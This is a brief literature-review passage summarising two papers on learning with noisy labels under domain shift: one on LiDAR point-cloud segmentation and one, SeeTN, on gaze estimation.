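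Cross-domain comparison is impossible with only one training domain. *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) addresses this case for LiDAR, which measures a scene as a cloud of points. The task is to label every point, and label errors arise because objects hide one another or are too far away to produce many points. The method checks for consistency between differently altered views of the same scan, and replaces single labels with sets of possible and excluded classes.

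*See Through the Noise* (2026) takes the idea of checking a label against the features beyond classification to gaze estimation, where the label is the direction in which a person is looking. Its method, SeeTN, arranges the features so that their relations match those between the labels, and treats an image as noisy when its features are inconsistent with its label. The paper reports better accuracy on new domains without a loss on the training domain, but acknowledges that its rule for separating clean from noisy images is relatively simple.
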